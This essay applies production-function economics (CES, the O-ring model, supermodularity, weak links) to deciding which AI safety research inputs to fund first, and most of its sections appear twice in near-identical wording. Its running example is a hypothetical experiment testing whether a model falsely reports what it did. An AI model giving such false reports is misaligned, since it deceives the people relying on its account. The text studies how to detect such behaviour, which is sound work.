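# How AI safety tools, staff and compute depend on one another, and in what order to fund them

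## The inputs to AI safety research and how economists model their dependence

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, through error, misuse or goals their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent non-profits carry it out; companies, governments and philanthropic foundations pay for it. The work needs several inputs at once. An experiment on a large AI model takes software and test material, people who know how to use them, permission to use the model, and processing power to run it. These inputs rarely become available together. A funder can pay for software before anyone is trained to use it, or train researchers who then have no processing power, so it has to decide what to pay for first.

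Economists have modeled how the output of factories, firms and whole economies depends on a combination of inputs, and how much a shortage of one input lowers the usefulness of the rest. Most of this theory comes from outside AI, and the few recent papers that apply it to AI mainly cover capability research, which makes AI models more powerful. Nobody appears to have estimated the key quantities for safety research, so for now the theory is more useful for framing the choice of what to fund first than for settling it.

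### One project, four inputs

A hypothetical team wants to know whether a newly released model deceives its users. The team gives the model a task in which an honest report would count as a failure, then checks whether the model's report matches what it did. Suppose the true rate of false reports is 1%.

The project needs tools, meaning the software, datasets, test suites and procedures that safety researchers use, as distinct from the people and machines that run them. Here the tools are the written scenarios, a program that feeds them to the model and records the replies, and an automatic grader that flags suspicious replies. Without them, the team could type in scenarios by hand and read every reply, perhaps getting through fifty in a week. If 1% of runs produce a false report, there is about a 60% chance that fifty runs will contain none. With a thousand runs, that chance falls below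 one in 20,000.

AI safety research needs staff, meaning the researchers, engineers, managers and grantmakers who do or direct safety work. With tools but no staff, a program can still run the scenarios overnight and record the flagged replies. But a false report may be a lie, an honest mistake or role-play that the scenario invited. Distinguishing these takes control experiments, such as running the same scenario with the incentive to lie removed, and someone has to design them. Without staff, the program can count false statements but can't establish whether any of them were deceptive.

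Model access is permission to use a model, ranging from ordinary queries to inspection of its internal workings. Without any access, a research team has to test a different model, so its findings are about that model. With queries alone, the team can compare what the model says with what it does, but if the model gives a false answer, the team cannot look inside it for signs that the true answer was available.

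The last input is compute, the processing power that experiments and AI models run on, whether owned, rented or given as credits. If compute runs short the team cannot afford its thousand runs, and it is back to fifty and the 60% chance of finding nothing. That is the same symptom as a shortage of tools, which is one reason why outsiders can find it hard to tell which input a struggling project lacks. (The boundary between compute and model access also blurs in practice, since credits with an AI company buy both.)

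Losing model access ends this project. Losing tools makes it small and unreliable, but a determined team could partly make up for the loss by working long hours. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the output that each combination of inputs can yield. The output of safety research is hard to count, but "reliable findings per year" can serve as a stand-in. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more small unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other, and substitutes if they can replace one another to produce the same output.

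Most pairs of inputs are partly complements and partly substitutes. A second engineer may raise the value of an extra hour of compute (complements) and also let the team get the same result with fewer hours of compute (substitutes). What matters for funding is how easily one input can replace another, which the elasticity of substitution measures. At an elasticity of zero, one input cannot replace another at all. Below one, a scarce input limits output however much there is of the others. Above one, that limit disappears, and economists call the inputs "gross substitutes".

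One way to see what the number means is to watch how an organisation reacts to prices. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model an AI company that buys research compute and human labour at the lowest cost for a given amount of research. In their model the ratio of compute to labour rises with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and the elasticity of substitution is the rate at which it does so. If pay goes up 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5% more compute per researcher, and a company with an elasticity of 2 about 20% more. There are plausible stories for either side of one. Researchers who design experiments more carefully can get by with fewer or smaller runs, which makes labour a replacement for compute; but at some point ideas need testing at scale, and no amount of thought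 removes that cost. (Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates, from four AI companies, fall on opposite sides of one.)

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses plain "elasticity" to mean the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. When inputs replace each other poorly, the plain elasticity of an abundant input drops as more of it is added, and Cunningham and colleagues define a bottleneck by that drop. Their list of possible bottlenecks in AI research contains human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI models as researchers. Model access is not on the list, presumably because an AI company already has its own models, so the list applies only partly to outside safety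 groups.

The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution goes by the initials CES. For tools $T$, staff $S$ and compute $C$, with equal weights, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}S^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $Y$ is output, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution and $\rho$ is just a convenient way of writing it. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, points out that this is what statisticians call a power mean. So output is a kind of average of the inputs, and the elasticity determines which kind:

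- With $\sigma = 0$ ($\rho$ going to minus infinity) output equals the smallest input. This is the fixed-proportions case, which economists call Leontief after Wassily Leontief. Left shoes and right shoes are the usual example.
- With $\sigma = 0.5$ ($\rho = -1$) output is the harmonic mean, which leans heavily towards the small values.
- With $\sigma = 1$ ($\rho$ going to 0) output is the geometric mean. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, $T^{1/3}S^{1/3}C^{1/3}$.
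- With $\sigma$ infinite ($\rho = 1$) output is the ordinary arithmetic mean. The inputs are perfect substitutes, and only their total counts.

### A worked example

Suppose a field has all the model access it needs, plus four units of tools, one of staff and one of compute, where one unit of each makes a balanced project of size one. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals of these three amounts, or $3/(1/4 + 1 + 1) = 1.33$. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases and shows how output changes when the field gets more of an input.

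| Elasticity of substitution | Output now | Gain from doubling staff | Gain from doubling tools | Gain from doubling staff and compute | Output with unlimited tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.93 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | no limit |

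Every row has the same stock of inputs, but the best single purchase changes with the elasticity. If the inputs replace each other perfectly, the funder should double the tools, because there are more of them to double. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling any one input multiplies output by 1.26. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling staff raises output almost five times as much as doubling tools, and even an infinite supply of tools would add only 0.17. So a funder who says "more tools would obviously help" and one who says "we have plenty of tools already" might disagree only about the elasticity.

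In the fixed-proportions row, doubling staff or compute alone does nothing, because the other is equally short. Only buying more of both helps. A funder who tried each alone and saw no result could reasonably but wrongly conclude that neither was worth the money.

Comparing doublings is slightly unfair, since doubling tools here means adding four units and doubling staff means adding one. For small purchases, marginal products are the fair comparison. Under CES with equal weights, the marginal product of staff is $4^{1/\sigma}$ times that of tools. This ratio is 1 for perfect substitutes, 4 for Cobb-Douglas and 16 at an elasticity of 0.5.

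Which input is binding depends on prices, because the binding input is the one that would currently raise output most per extra dollar spent on it. At an elasticity of 0.5, staff are a better buy than tools unless a unit of tools costs less than a sixteenth as much as a unit of staff. Software that thousands of people can copy could plausibly be that cheap, so the scarcest input is not automatically the binding one. Any answer about which input is binding also goes out of date quickly, and a large enough grant can change it by itself. If the funder doubles staff from one unit to two, an extra bit of compute goes from being worth the same as an extra bit of staff to being worth four times as much.

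CES restricts every pair of inputs to the same elasticity. This is plainly wrong for the deception project, where an engineer can make up for a missing grader by writing one but can't do the same for a missing permission. Economists often avoid the restriction by nesting one CES function inside another, so that tools and staff combine with a high elasticity, and their combined output then combines with compute, or access, with a low one. Nesting adds more parameters to guess.

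Cobb-Douglas functions are common in work on research and growth, but they require caution because they fix the elasticity of substitution between inputs at one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses one in which new ideas depend on capital, labour and the existing stock of ideas, with compute as the capital. The form is convenient partly because, in a competitive market, each input's exponent can be read from its share of spending. Besiroglu and colleagues put capital's share at between 3% and 20% of research spending across US science and engineering fields. From a dataset of 151 computer-vision models, they estimate that research using deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as research in those fields. This is useful evidence that AI research depends heavily on compute. It is weaker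 evidence on whether compute can replace people, because the elasticity is fixed in advance, although they report that their results hold at other values.

### Quality that quantity cannot replace

The CES formula treats all units of staff as identical. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) starts from the observation that in many processes one badly done task ruins the product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, a rubber seal called an O-ring, malfunctioned in the cold.

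Kremer gives each worker a quality $q$ between zero and one: the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, if that worker does the task. A $q$ of 0.95 may describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and wrecks the product otherwise, or someone who always knocks 5% off its value. Expected output is then

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n\right) n B$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ governs how much capital matters, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes mistakes. The qualities multiply. Ten tasks at 0.95 each keep 60% of the value, and ten tasks at 0.99 keep 90%. Halve the quality of two tasks, and output falls by 75%.

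Kremer also concludes from that last example that the value of improving any of the remaining tasks falls by 75%, which reduces the incentive to get better at them. This is probably the more important conclusion for funders. If a deception test has a poor grader and poor scenarios, a brilliant statistician adds only a quarter of what she would elsewhere, so she may well leave.

Kremer's model adds to CES a reason why more of an input may not help even when that input is the bottleneck. It assumes that within a production chain quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A funder who concludes that there are too few staff and hires three people who cannot tell role-play from deception has added staff without adding the quality, $q$, that the work requires.

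The model also implies that, within a single project, improving the weakest step has the highest return. With four steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, raising the weak one by 0.1 adds 0.073 to the product of the qualities, while raising a strong one by the same amount adds 0.041. Across projects, however, one more good input adds most to a project that already does everything else well. In Kremer's model, such firms outbid the rest for skilled workers, so good workers end up with good colleagues. Suppose one team does its other three steps at 0.9 and another does them at 0.6. A better grader that raises the fourth step by 0.1 adds 0.073 for the first team and 0.022 for the second. Fixing the weakest link is therefore a rule for choosing which step to improve within a project, and using it to choose which project to fund would send the best tools to the teams least able to use them.

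Careful work matters even more when a method has more steps. In Kremer's model, firms choose how many tasks their technology involves, and those with better workers choose more complicated processes because each added task is another chance to spoil the whole product. A new tool that allows a ten-step experiment instead of a three-step one therefore helps a careful team but may set a sloppy one back.

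Some of Kremer's assumptions are too strict for research. He treats mistakes by different workers as independent and, in the main version of the model, assumes nobody downstream catches them. In research, two middling graders who label the same transcripts separately and then argue about the differences will often do better than either alone, so quantity can sometimes replace quality. An outside team can also repeat a surprising result to check it. Kremer considers a sequential version too, in which workers can spot defects and stop wasting effort on them. In that version, the best workers go to the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. For the deception project, that would mean spending the most on whoever interprets the results.

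He also notes that markets tend to clear a bottleneck because whoever supplies the missing skill earns high returns, but that this may fail when the weak input is a public good such as electricity or police protection. Freely shared safety tools resemble public goods in that many teams would benefit from a better grader, but no single team can charge the rest for building it.

### Practices that pay only together

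Both CES and the O-ring model assume that a funder can increase inputs a little at a time, but many of a research organisation's choices come in discrete steps. It either adopts a shared test suite or doesn't, and model access tends to progress from queries to permission to retrain the model, then to inspection of its internals. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the economics of such choices. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), they used it to explain why factories changed their equipment, product lines and organisation together. Their method requires neither smooth functions nor the usual assumption of diminishing returns.

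The central idea is supermodularity. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call a group of activities complements if doing more of any of them increases the return to doing more of the others. All that this requires is an ordering, some sense in which one option is "more" than another. For two practices A and B, with $f$ as the payoff, the condition is

$$f(\text{A and B}) - f(\text{B alone}) \;\geq\; f(\text{A alone}) - f(\text{neither})$$

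In words, A is worth at least as much to an organisation that already does B as to one that doesn't. The general version covers any number of practices, each with any number of levels. Milgrom and Roberts show that it can be established by checking every pair of practices while holding the rest fixed.

Suppose a safety group's work is currently worth 10. If the group adopts a large shared test suite, its researchers lose weeks to maintaining software they don't understand, and the value falls to 8. If it instead hires an infrastructure engineer, she has little to maintain and her salary takes money from research, so the value falls to 7. If it does both, the value rises to 15. Either change alone makes the group worse off, but together they raise the value of its work by half. This cannot happen under CES, where an extra unit of an input never reduces output, though it may add less than it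 costs.

An organisation may therefore be far from the best it could do even when no single change would improve it. Moving to the better arrangement can also mean passing through one that is worse than either, which tempts managers to abandon a reform halfway. Milgrom and Roberts use this to interpret the patchy record of Western attempts to copy Japanese business practice. Firms that imported single elements often failed, while some notable successes adopted many at roughly the same time. They acknowledge that their essay is interpretive and contains no formal model of Japanese organisation, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

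If the inputs are complements in this sense and one of them becomes cheaper, the best response is to use more of all of them (or at least no less of any), and each increase strengthens the case for the next. This theorem requires that raising one input never forces a cut in another, a condition that a fixed budget violates. It applies to a foundation that can bring in new money when opportunities improve. For such a foundation, cheaper compute is a reason to spend more on people and tools as well. The theorem does not automatically apply to a foundation dividing a set sum, since buying one complement then delays buying another.

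Evidence on whole systems is hard to find. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of empirical studies of complementarity in organisations, calls for research on many elements at once because a few selected ones capture an organisational system poorly. Anyone trying to learn from past safety grants would face the same difficulty. If a tool grant disappoints, that result alone does not show whether the tool was bad or was good but lacked the staff or compute it needed.

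### Weak links and feedback

At the end of the twentieth century, income per person in the United States was more than fifty times that in Ethiopia or Tanzania, and ordinary differences in investment are too small to explain the gap. Jones attributes part of it to complementarity among a great many inputs. The instruction manual for making socks is not much use if the knitting machines cannot get through customs, the power supply is erratic or nobody knows who will buy the socks. Jones models this with the CES function again, with a continuum of inputs instead of three, and takes the elasticity to be below one for the goods that firms buy from each other. The lower the elasticity, the more a firm's output depends on whatever it does worst, which is where the phrase "weak links" comes from.

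The main addition to CES, besides more terms, is that outputs become inputs. A power station needs steel and banking services, and steelworks and banks need power, so a fault in one lowers output in the others, which then lowers its own output further. About half of all output goes into making further output, on Jones's figures. With a share of half for these intermediate goods, an initial gain of 1 leads to a further 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of 2. Including the similar loop through investment in machinery, where the share is about a third, raises the multiplier to 3. Doubling productivity then raises output eightfold, compared with 2.8-fold without intermediate goods.

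Safety research has loops of this kind. Transcripts from one deception study become test data for the next, and a grader that one team builds to check its own results gets used in another team's experiment. The field therefore produces some of its own tools, so funding staff now also partly funds later tools. The strength of the loop depends on the share of safety output that goes back into safety research. I am not aware of any measurement of that share, so applying the factor of 2 or 3 to safety grants would be a guess.

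## The inputs to AI safety research and how economists model their dependence

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, through error, misuse or goals their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent non-profits carry it out, and companies, governments and philanthropic foundations fund it. The work needs several inputs at once. An experiment on a large AI model requires software and test material, people who know how to use them, permission to use the model, and processing power. These inputs rarely become available together. Funders therefore have to decide what to pay for first, because they can pay for software before anyone is trained to use it, or train researchers who then have no processing power.

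Economists have studied the same kind of problem in factories, firms and whole economies. They model how output depends on a combination of inputs, and how much a shortage of one input makes the others less useful. Most of this theory was developed outside AI, and the few recent papers that apply it to AI mainly cover capability research, which aims to make AI models more powerful. Nobody appears to have estimated the key quantities for safety research, so for now the theory helps more with framing the choice of what to fund first than with settling it.

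### One project, four inputs

A hypothetical team wants to know whether a newly released model deceives its users. The team gives the model a task in which an honest report would count as a failure, then checks whether the model's report matches what it did. Suppose the true rate of false reports is 1%.

The project needs tools, meaning the software, datasets, test suites and procedures that safety researchers use, as distinct from the people and machines that run them. Here the tools are the written scenarios, a program that feeds them to the model and records the replies, and an automatic grader that flags suspicious replies. Without these, the team could type in scenarios by hand and read every reply, perhaps getting through fifty in a week. But at a 1% rate of false reports, fifty runs have about a 60% chance of containing none. With a thousand runs, that chance drops below one in 20,000.

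AI safety research needs staff: the researchers, engineers, managers and grantmakers who do or direct the work. With tools but no staff, a program can still run test scenarios and count the false replies, but it can't establish whether the model was deceptive. A false reply may be a lie, an honest mistake or role-play that the scenario invited. Telling these apart takes control experiments, such as running the same scenario with the incentive to lie removed, and someone has to design them.

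Model access is permission to use a model, from ordinary queries up to inspection of its internal workings. Without any access, the team has to test a different model and learns only about that one. With queries alone, it can compare the model's words with its actions, but it cannot look inside for signs that the model had the true answer available when it produced a false one.

The last input is compute, the processing power that experiments and AI models run on, whether owned, rented or given as credits. If compute runs short the team cannot afford its thousand runs, and it is back to fifty and the 60% chance of finding nothing. That is the same symptom as a shortage of tools, which is one reason why outsiders can find it hard to tell which input a struggling project lacks. (The boundary between compute and model access also blurs in practice, since credits with an AI company buy both.)

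Losing model access ends this project. Losing tools leaves it small and unreliable, but a determined team could partly make up for the loss by working long hours. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution.

### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the output that each combination of inputs can yield. The output of safety research is hard to count, but "reliable findings per year" will do as a stand-in. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more small unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other to produce the same output.

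Most pairs of inputs are partly complements and partly substitutes. For example, a second engineer may raise the value of an extra hour of compute (complements) and also let the team get the same result with fewer hours of compute (substitutes). How easily one input can replace another matters most for funding, and the elasticity of substitution measures this. At an elasticity of zero, one input cannot replace another at all. Below one, a scarce input limits output however much there is of the others. Above one, that limit disappears, and economists call the inputs "gross substitutes".

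One way to see what the number means is to watch how an organisation reacts to prices. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model an AI company that buys research compute and human labour at the lowest cost for a given amount of research. In their model the ratio of compute to labour rises with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and the elasticity of substitution is the rate at which it does so. If pay goes up 10% relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 will use about 5% more compute per researcher, and a company with an elasticity of 2 about 20% more. There are plausible stories for either side of one. Researchers who design experiments more carefully can get by with fewer or smaller runs, which makes labour a replacement for compute; but at some point ideas need testing at scale, and no amount of thought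 removes that cost. (Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates, from four AI companies, fall on opposite sides of one.)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "elasticity" in its plain sense, meaning the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. This differs from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When inputs replace each other poorly, the plain elasticity of an abundant input falls as more of it is added, and that fall is the bottleneck. The possible bottlenecks in AI research that the paper discusses are human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI models as researchers. It does not include model access, presumably because an AI company already has its own models, so the list only partly applies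 to outside safety groups.

The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution goes by the initials CES. For tools $T$, staff $S$ and compute $C$, with equal weights, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}S^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{3}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $Y$ is output, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution and $\rho$ is just a convenient way of writing it. Statisticians call this a power mean, as Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, points out. So output is a kind of average of the inputs, and the elasticity determines which kind:

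- With $\sigma = 0$ ($\rho$ going to minus infinity) output equals the smallest input. This is the fixed-proportions case, which economists call Leontief after Wassily Leontief. Left shoes and right shoes are the usual example.
- With $\sigma = 0.5$ ($\rho = -1$) output is the harmonic mean, which leans heavily towards the small values.
- With $\sigma = 1$ ($\rho$ going to 0) output is the geometric mean. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, $T^{1/3}S^{1/3}C^{1/3}$.
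- With $\sigma$ infinite ($\rho = 1$) output is the ordinary arithmetic mean. The inputs are perfect substitutes, and only their total counts.

### A worked example

Suppose a field already has the model access it needs, and has four units of tools, one of staff and one of compute. The units are chosen so that one each of tools, staff and compute makes a balanced project of size one. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals of these quantities, or $3/(1/4 + 1 + 1) = 1.33$. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases and shows how output changes when the field gets more of an input.

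| Elasticity of substitution | Output now | Gain from doubling staff | Gain from doubling tools | Gain from doubling staff and compute | Output with unlimited tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.93 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | no limit |

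Every row has the same stock of inputs, but the best single purchase changes with the elasticity of substitution. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, doubling tools raises output most, because there are more of them to double. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling any one input multiplies output by 1.26. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling staff adds almost five times as much as doubling tools, and even unlimited free tools would add only 0.17. So a funder who thinks more tools would obviously help and one who thinks the field already has plenty might agree on every count of what the field has and disagree only about the elasticity.

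In the fixed-proportions row, doubling staff or compute alone does nothing because the other is equally short, so a funder has to buy more of both. A funder who tried each alone and saw no result could reasonably but wrongly conclude that neither was worth the money.

Comparing doublings is slightly unfair, since doubling tools here adds four units and doubling staff adds only one. For small purchases, the fair comparison is between marginal products. Under CES with equal weights, the marginal product of staff is $4^{1/\sigma}$ times that of tools. This ratio is 1 for perfect substitutes, 4 for Cobb-Douglas and 16 at an elasticity of 0.5.

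The binding input is the one whose increase would currently raise output most per dollar. At an elasticity of 0.5, staff are a better buy than tools unless a unit of tools costs less than a sixteenth as much as a unit of staff. That price is plausible for software that thousands of people can copy, so the input in shortest supply is not necessarily the binding one. Any answer to "what does the field need most?" also goes out of date quickly, and a large enough grant can change it. If the funder doubles staff from one unit to two, an extra bit of compute goes from being worth the same as an extra bit of staff to being worth four times as much.

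CES requires every pair of inputs to have the same elasticity. This is plainly wrong for the deception project, where an engineer can write a missing grader but can't make up for a missing permission. Economists often get round this by nesting one CES function inside another. Tools and staff first combine with a high elasticity, and the result then combines with compute, or access, with a low one. Nesting requires guessing more parameters.

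Work on research and growth often uses Cobb-Douglas functions, which fix the elasticity of substitution between inputs at one. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use a function of this type in which new ideas depend on capital, labour and the existing stock of ideas, with compute as the capital. The form is convenient partly because, in a competitive market, each input's exponent can be inferred from its share of spending. They put capital at between 3% and 20% of research spending across US science and engineering fields. Using a dataset of 151 computer-vision models, they estimate that research with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US practice. This is useful evidence that compute weighs heavily in AI research. It is weaker evidence on whether compute can replace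 people, because the function assumes the elasticity, though Besiroglu and colleagues report that their results hold for other values.

### Quality that quantity cannot replace

The CES formula treats all units of staff as identical. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the observation that in many processes one badly done task ruins the product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

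Kremer gives each worker a quality $q$ between zero and one: the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, if that worker does the task. A $q$ of 0.95 may describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and wrecks the product otherwise, or someone who always knocks 5% off its value. Expected output is then

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n\right) n B$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $k$ is capital, $\alpha$ governs how much capital matters, and $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes mistakes. The qualities multiply. Ten tasks at 0.95 each keep 60% of the value, and ten tasks at 0.99 keep 90%. Halve the quality of two tasks, and output falls by 75%.

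In that last example, the value of improving any of the remaining tasks also falls by 75%, and so does the incentive to improve them. This half of the example is probably more important for funders. If a deception test's grader and scenarios are each half as good as they should be, a brilliant statistician adds a quarter of what she otherwise would, and she may well notice this and go elsewhere.

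The model adds to CES a reason why more of an input may not help even when that input is the limiting one. Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. A funder who diagnoses "too few staff" and hires three people who cannot tell role-play from deception has increased the number of staff but not their quality, $q$.

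In Kremer's model, a good input to a single project adds most at the weakest step. If four steps have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, raising the weak one by 0.1 adds 0.073 to their product, while raising a strong one by the same amount adds 0.041. Between projects, the input adds most where the other steps are already done well. Suppose one team does its other three steps at 0.9 and another does them at 0.6. A better grader that raises the fourth step by 0.1 adds 0.073 for the first team and 0.022 for the second. For the same reason, firms in the model that do everything else well outbid the rest for skilled workers, so good workers end up with good colleagues. The advice to "fix the weakest link" therefore applies to steps within a project, because using it to choose which project to fund would send the best tools to the teams least able to use them.

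Skill matters even more when methods are more elaborate. When firms in Kremer's model can choose how many tasks their technology involves, those with better workers choose more complicated processes, because each added task is another chance to spoil the whole product. A new tool that lets researchers run a ten-step experiment instead of a three-step one may therefore greatly help a careful team but worsen the results of a sloppy one.

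Some of the model's assumptions are too strict for research. Kremer treats mistakes by different workers as independent and, in the main version, has nobody downstream to catch them. In research, two middling graders who label the same transcripts separately and then argue about the differences will often do better than either alone, so quantity can replace quality. An outside team can also repeat a surprising result. In a sequential version of the model, workers can spot defects and stop wasting effort on them, and the best workers go to the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. For the deception project, that would mean putting the strongest people on interpreting the results.

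A bottleneck also creates high returns for whoever supplies the missing skill, which ought to help remove the bottleneck. Kremer notes that this may fail when the low-quality input is a public good, such as electricity or police protection. Freely shared safety tools seem similar, because many teams would benefit from a better grader, but the team that builds one and gives it away gets little of that benefit.

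### Practices that pay only together

CES and the O-ring model both work with inputs that a funder can increase a little at a time, but many of a research organisation's choices are discrete. It either adopts a shared test suite or doesn't, and model access tends to come in steps (queries, then permission to retrain the model, then inspection of its internals). *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) addresses a similar difficulty in modelling the shift from mass production to flexible factories, which combined new equipment with new forms of organisation. Its method does not require smooth functions or the convexity that economists usually assume.

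The central idea is supermodularity. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call a group of activities complements if doing more of any of them increases the return to doing more of the others. All that this requires is an ordering, some sense in which one option is "more" than another. For two practices A and B, with $f$ as the payoff, the condition is

$$f(\text{A and B}) - f(\text{B alone}) \;\geq\; f(\text{A alone}) - f(\text{neither})$$

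In words, A is worth at least as much to an organisation that already does B as to one that doesn't. The general version covers any number of practices, each with any number of levels, and checking every pair of practices with the rest held fixed is enough to show that it holds.

Suppose a safety group's work is currently worth 10. If it adopts a large shared test suite, its researchers lose weeks to maintaining software they don't understand, and the value falls to 8. If it instead hires an infrastructure engineer, she has little to maintain and her salary takes money from research, so the value falls to 7. If it does both, the value rises to 15. Either change alone looks like a mistake, but together they raise the value by half. This can't happen to output under CES, where an extra unit of an input may be worth less than it costs but never reduces output.

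An organisation may be far from the best it could do even when no single change would improve it. Reform can also make things worse before it makes them better, which tempts managers to abandon it halfway. Milgrom and Roberts use this to interpret the mixed record of foreign attempts to copy Japanese business practices. Attempts to import single practices often failed, while some notable successes adopted many at roughly the same time. They say their essay is interpretive and contains no formal model of Japanese organisation, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

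If the inputs are complements in this sense and one of them becomes cheaper, the best response is to use more of all of them (or at least no less of any), and each increase strengthens the case for the next. This theorem requires that raising one input never forces a cut in another, a condition that a fixed budget violates. The result therefore applies to a foundation that can bring in new money when opportunities improve. It does not automatically apply to one dividing a set sum, because buying one complement delays buying another. Such a foundation can't assume that cheaper compute is a reason to spend more on people and tools as well.

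Evidence on whole systems is hard to get. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of empirical studies of complementarity in organisations, calls for research on many elements at once, because a few selected elements capture an organisational system less well. Anyone trying to learn from past safety grants would face the same difficulty. Looking at one tool grant alone, a disappointing result could mean that the tool was bad, or that it was good but lacked the staff or compute it needed.

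### Weak links and feedback

Jones tries to explain why income per person in the United States was more than fifty times that in Ethiopia or Tanzania at the end of the twentieth century, a gap too large for differences in investment to account for. Part of his answer is that production depends on a great many complementary inputs. An instruction manual for making socks is not much use if import rules keep out the knitting machines, the power supply is erratic or nobody knows who will buy the socks. He models this with the same CES function, but with a continuum of inputs instead of three, and takes the elasticity to be below one for the goods that firms buy from each other. The lower the elasticity, the more output depends on whatever the firm does worst, which is why he writes of "weak links".

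Besides adding more terms to CES, this model lets outputs become inputs. A power station needs construction and banking services, and builders and banks need power, so a fault in one lowers output in the others, which then lowers its own output further. If half of all output goes into making further output (about the share of such intermediate goods on Jones's figures), an initial gain of 1 leads to a further 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of 2. Adding the similar loop through investment in machinery, where the share is about a third, raises the multiplier to 3. Doubling productivity then raises output eightfold, compared with 2.8-fold without the intermediate goods.

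Safety research has loops of this kind. Transcripts from one deception study can become test data for the next, and a grader that one team builds to check its own results can be used in another team's experiments. The field therefore produces some of its own tools, and funding staff today partly funds later tools. The strength of the loop depends on the share of safety output that is used in further safety research. That share does not seem to have been measured, so applying a factor of 2 or 3 to safety grants would be a guess.

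The weak-link model also has limits. Jones himself reports that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than one might expect, because inputs can substitute for one another. At the opposite extreme of his formula, output depends on the largest input rather than the smallest, which he compares to markets for superstars. Parts of research seem to work this way. If ten teams try ten ways of detecting deception and one works, the nine failures cost money but don't make the tenth less effective. The weak-link model seems to describe the steps within a project better than it describes a set of separate projects.

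The newest work applies the idea to automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft, finds that the main benefit of past automation in the United States came from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Yet *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are automated. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An automated researcher, an AI system that carries out research tasks with limited human direction, would similarly make some kinds of staff time abundant in safety work. Whatever the system cannot supply, perhaps model access or judgement about what to test, would then limit progress.

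### What the static models leave out

In the CES example, all inputs are available at once. Growth models include time in a limited way. In the model of Besiroglu and colleagues, capital wears out at a constant rate, and in Jones's simplest example, this year's output supplies next year's intermediate goods. Neither addresses a funder's choice of what to buy first.

Lead time is the time between paying for an input and being able to use it. A contract for rented compute can start within days, while a new researcher may need years of training, so inputs funded at the same time can become usable years apart.

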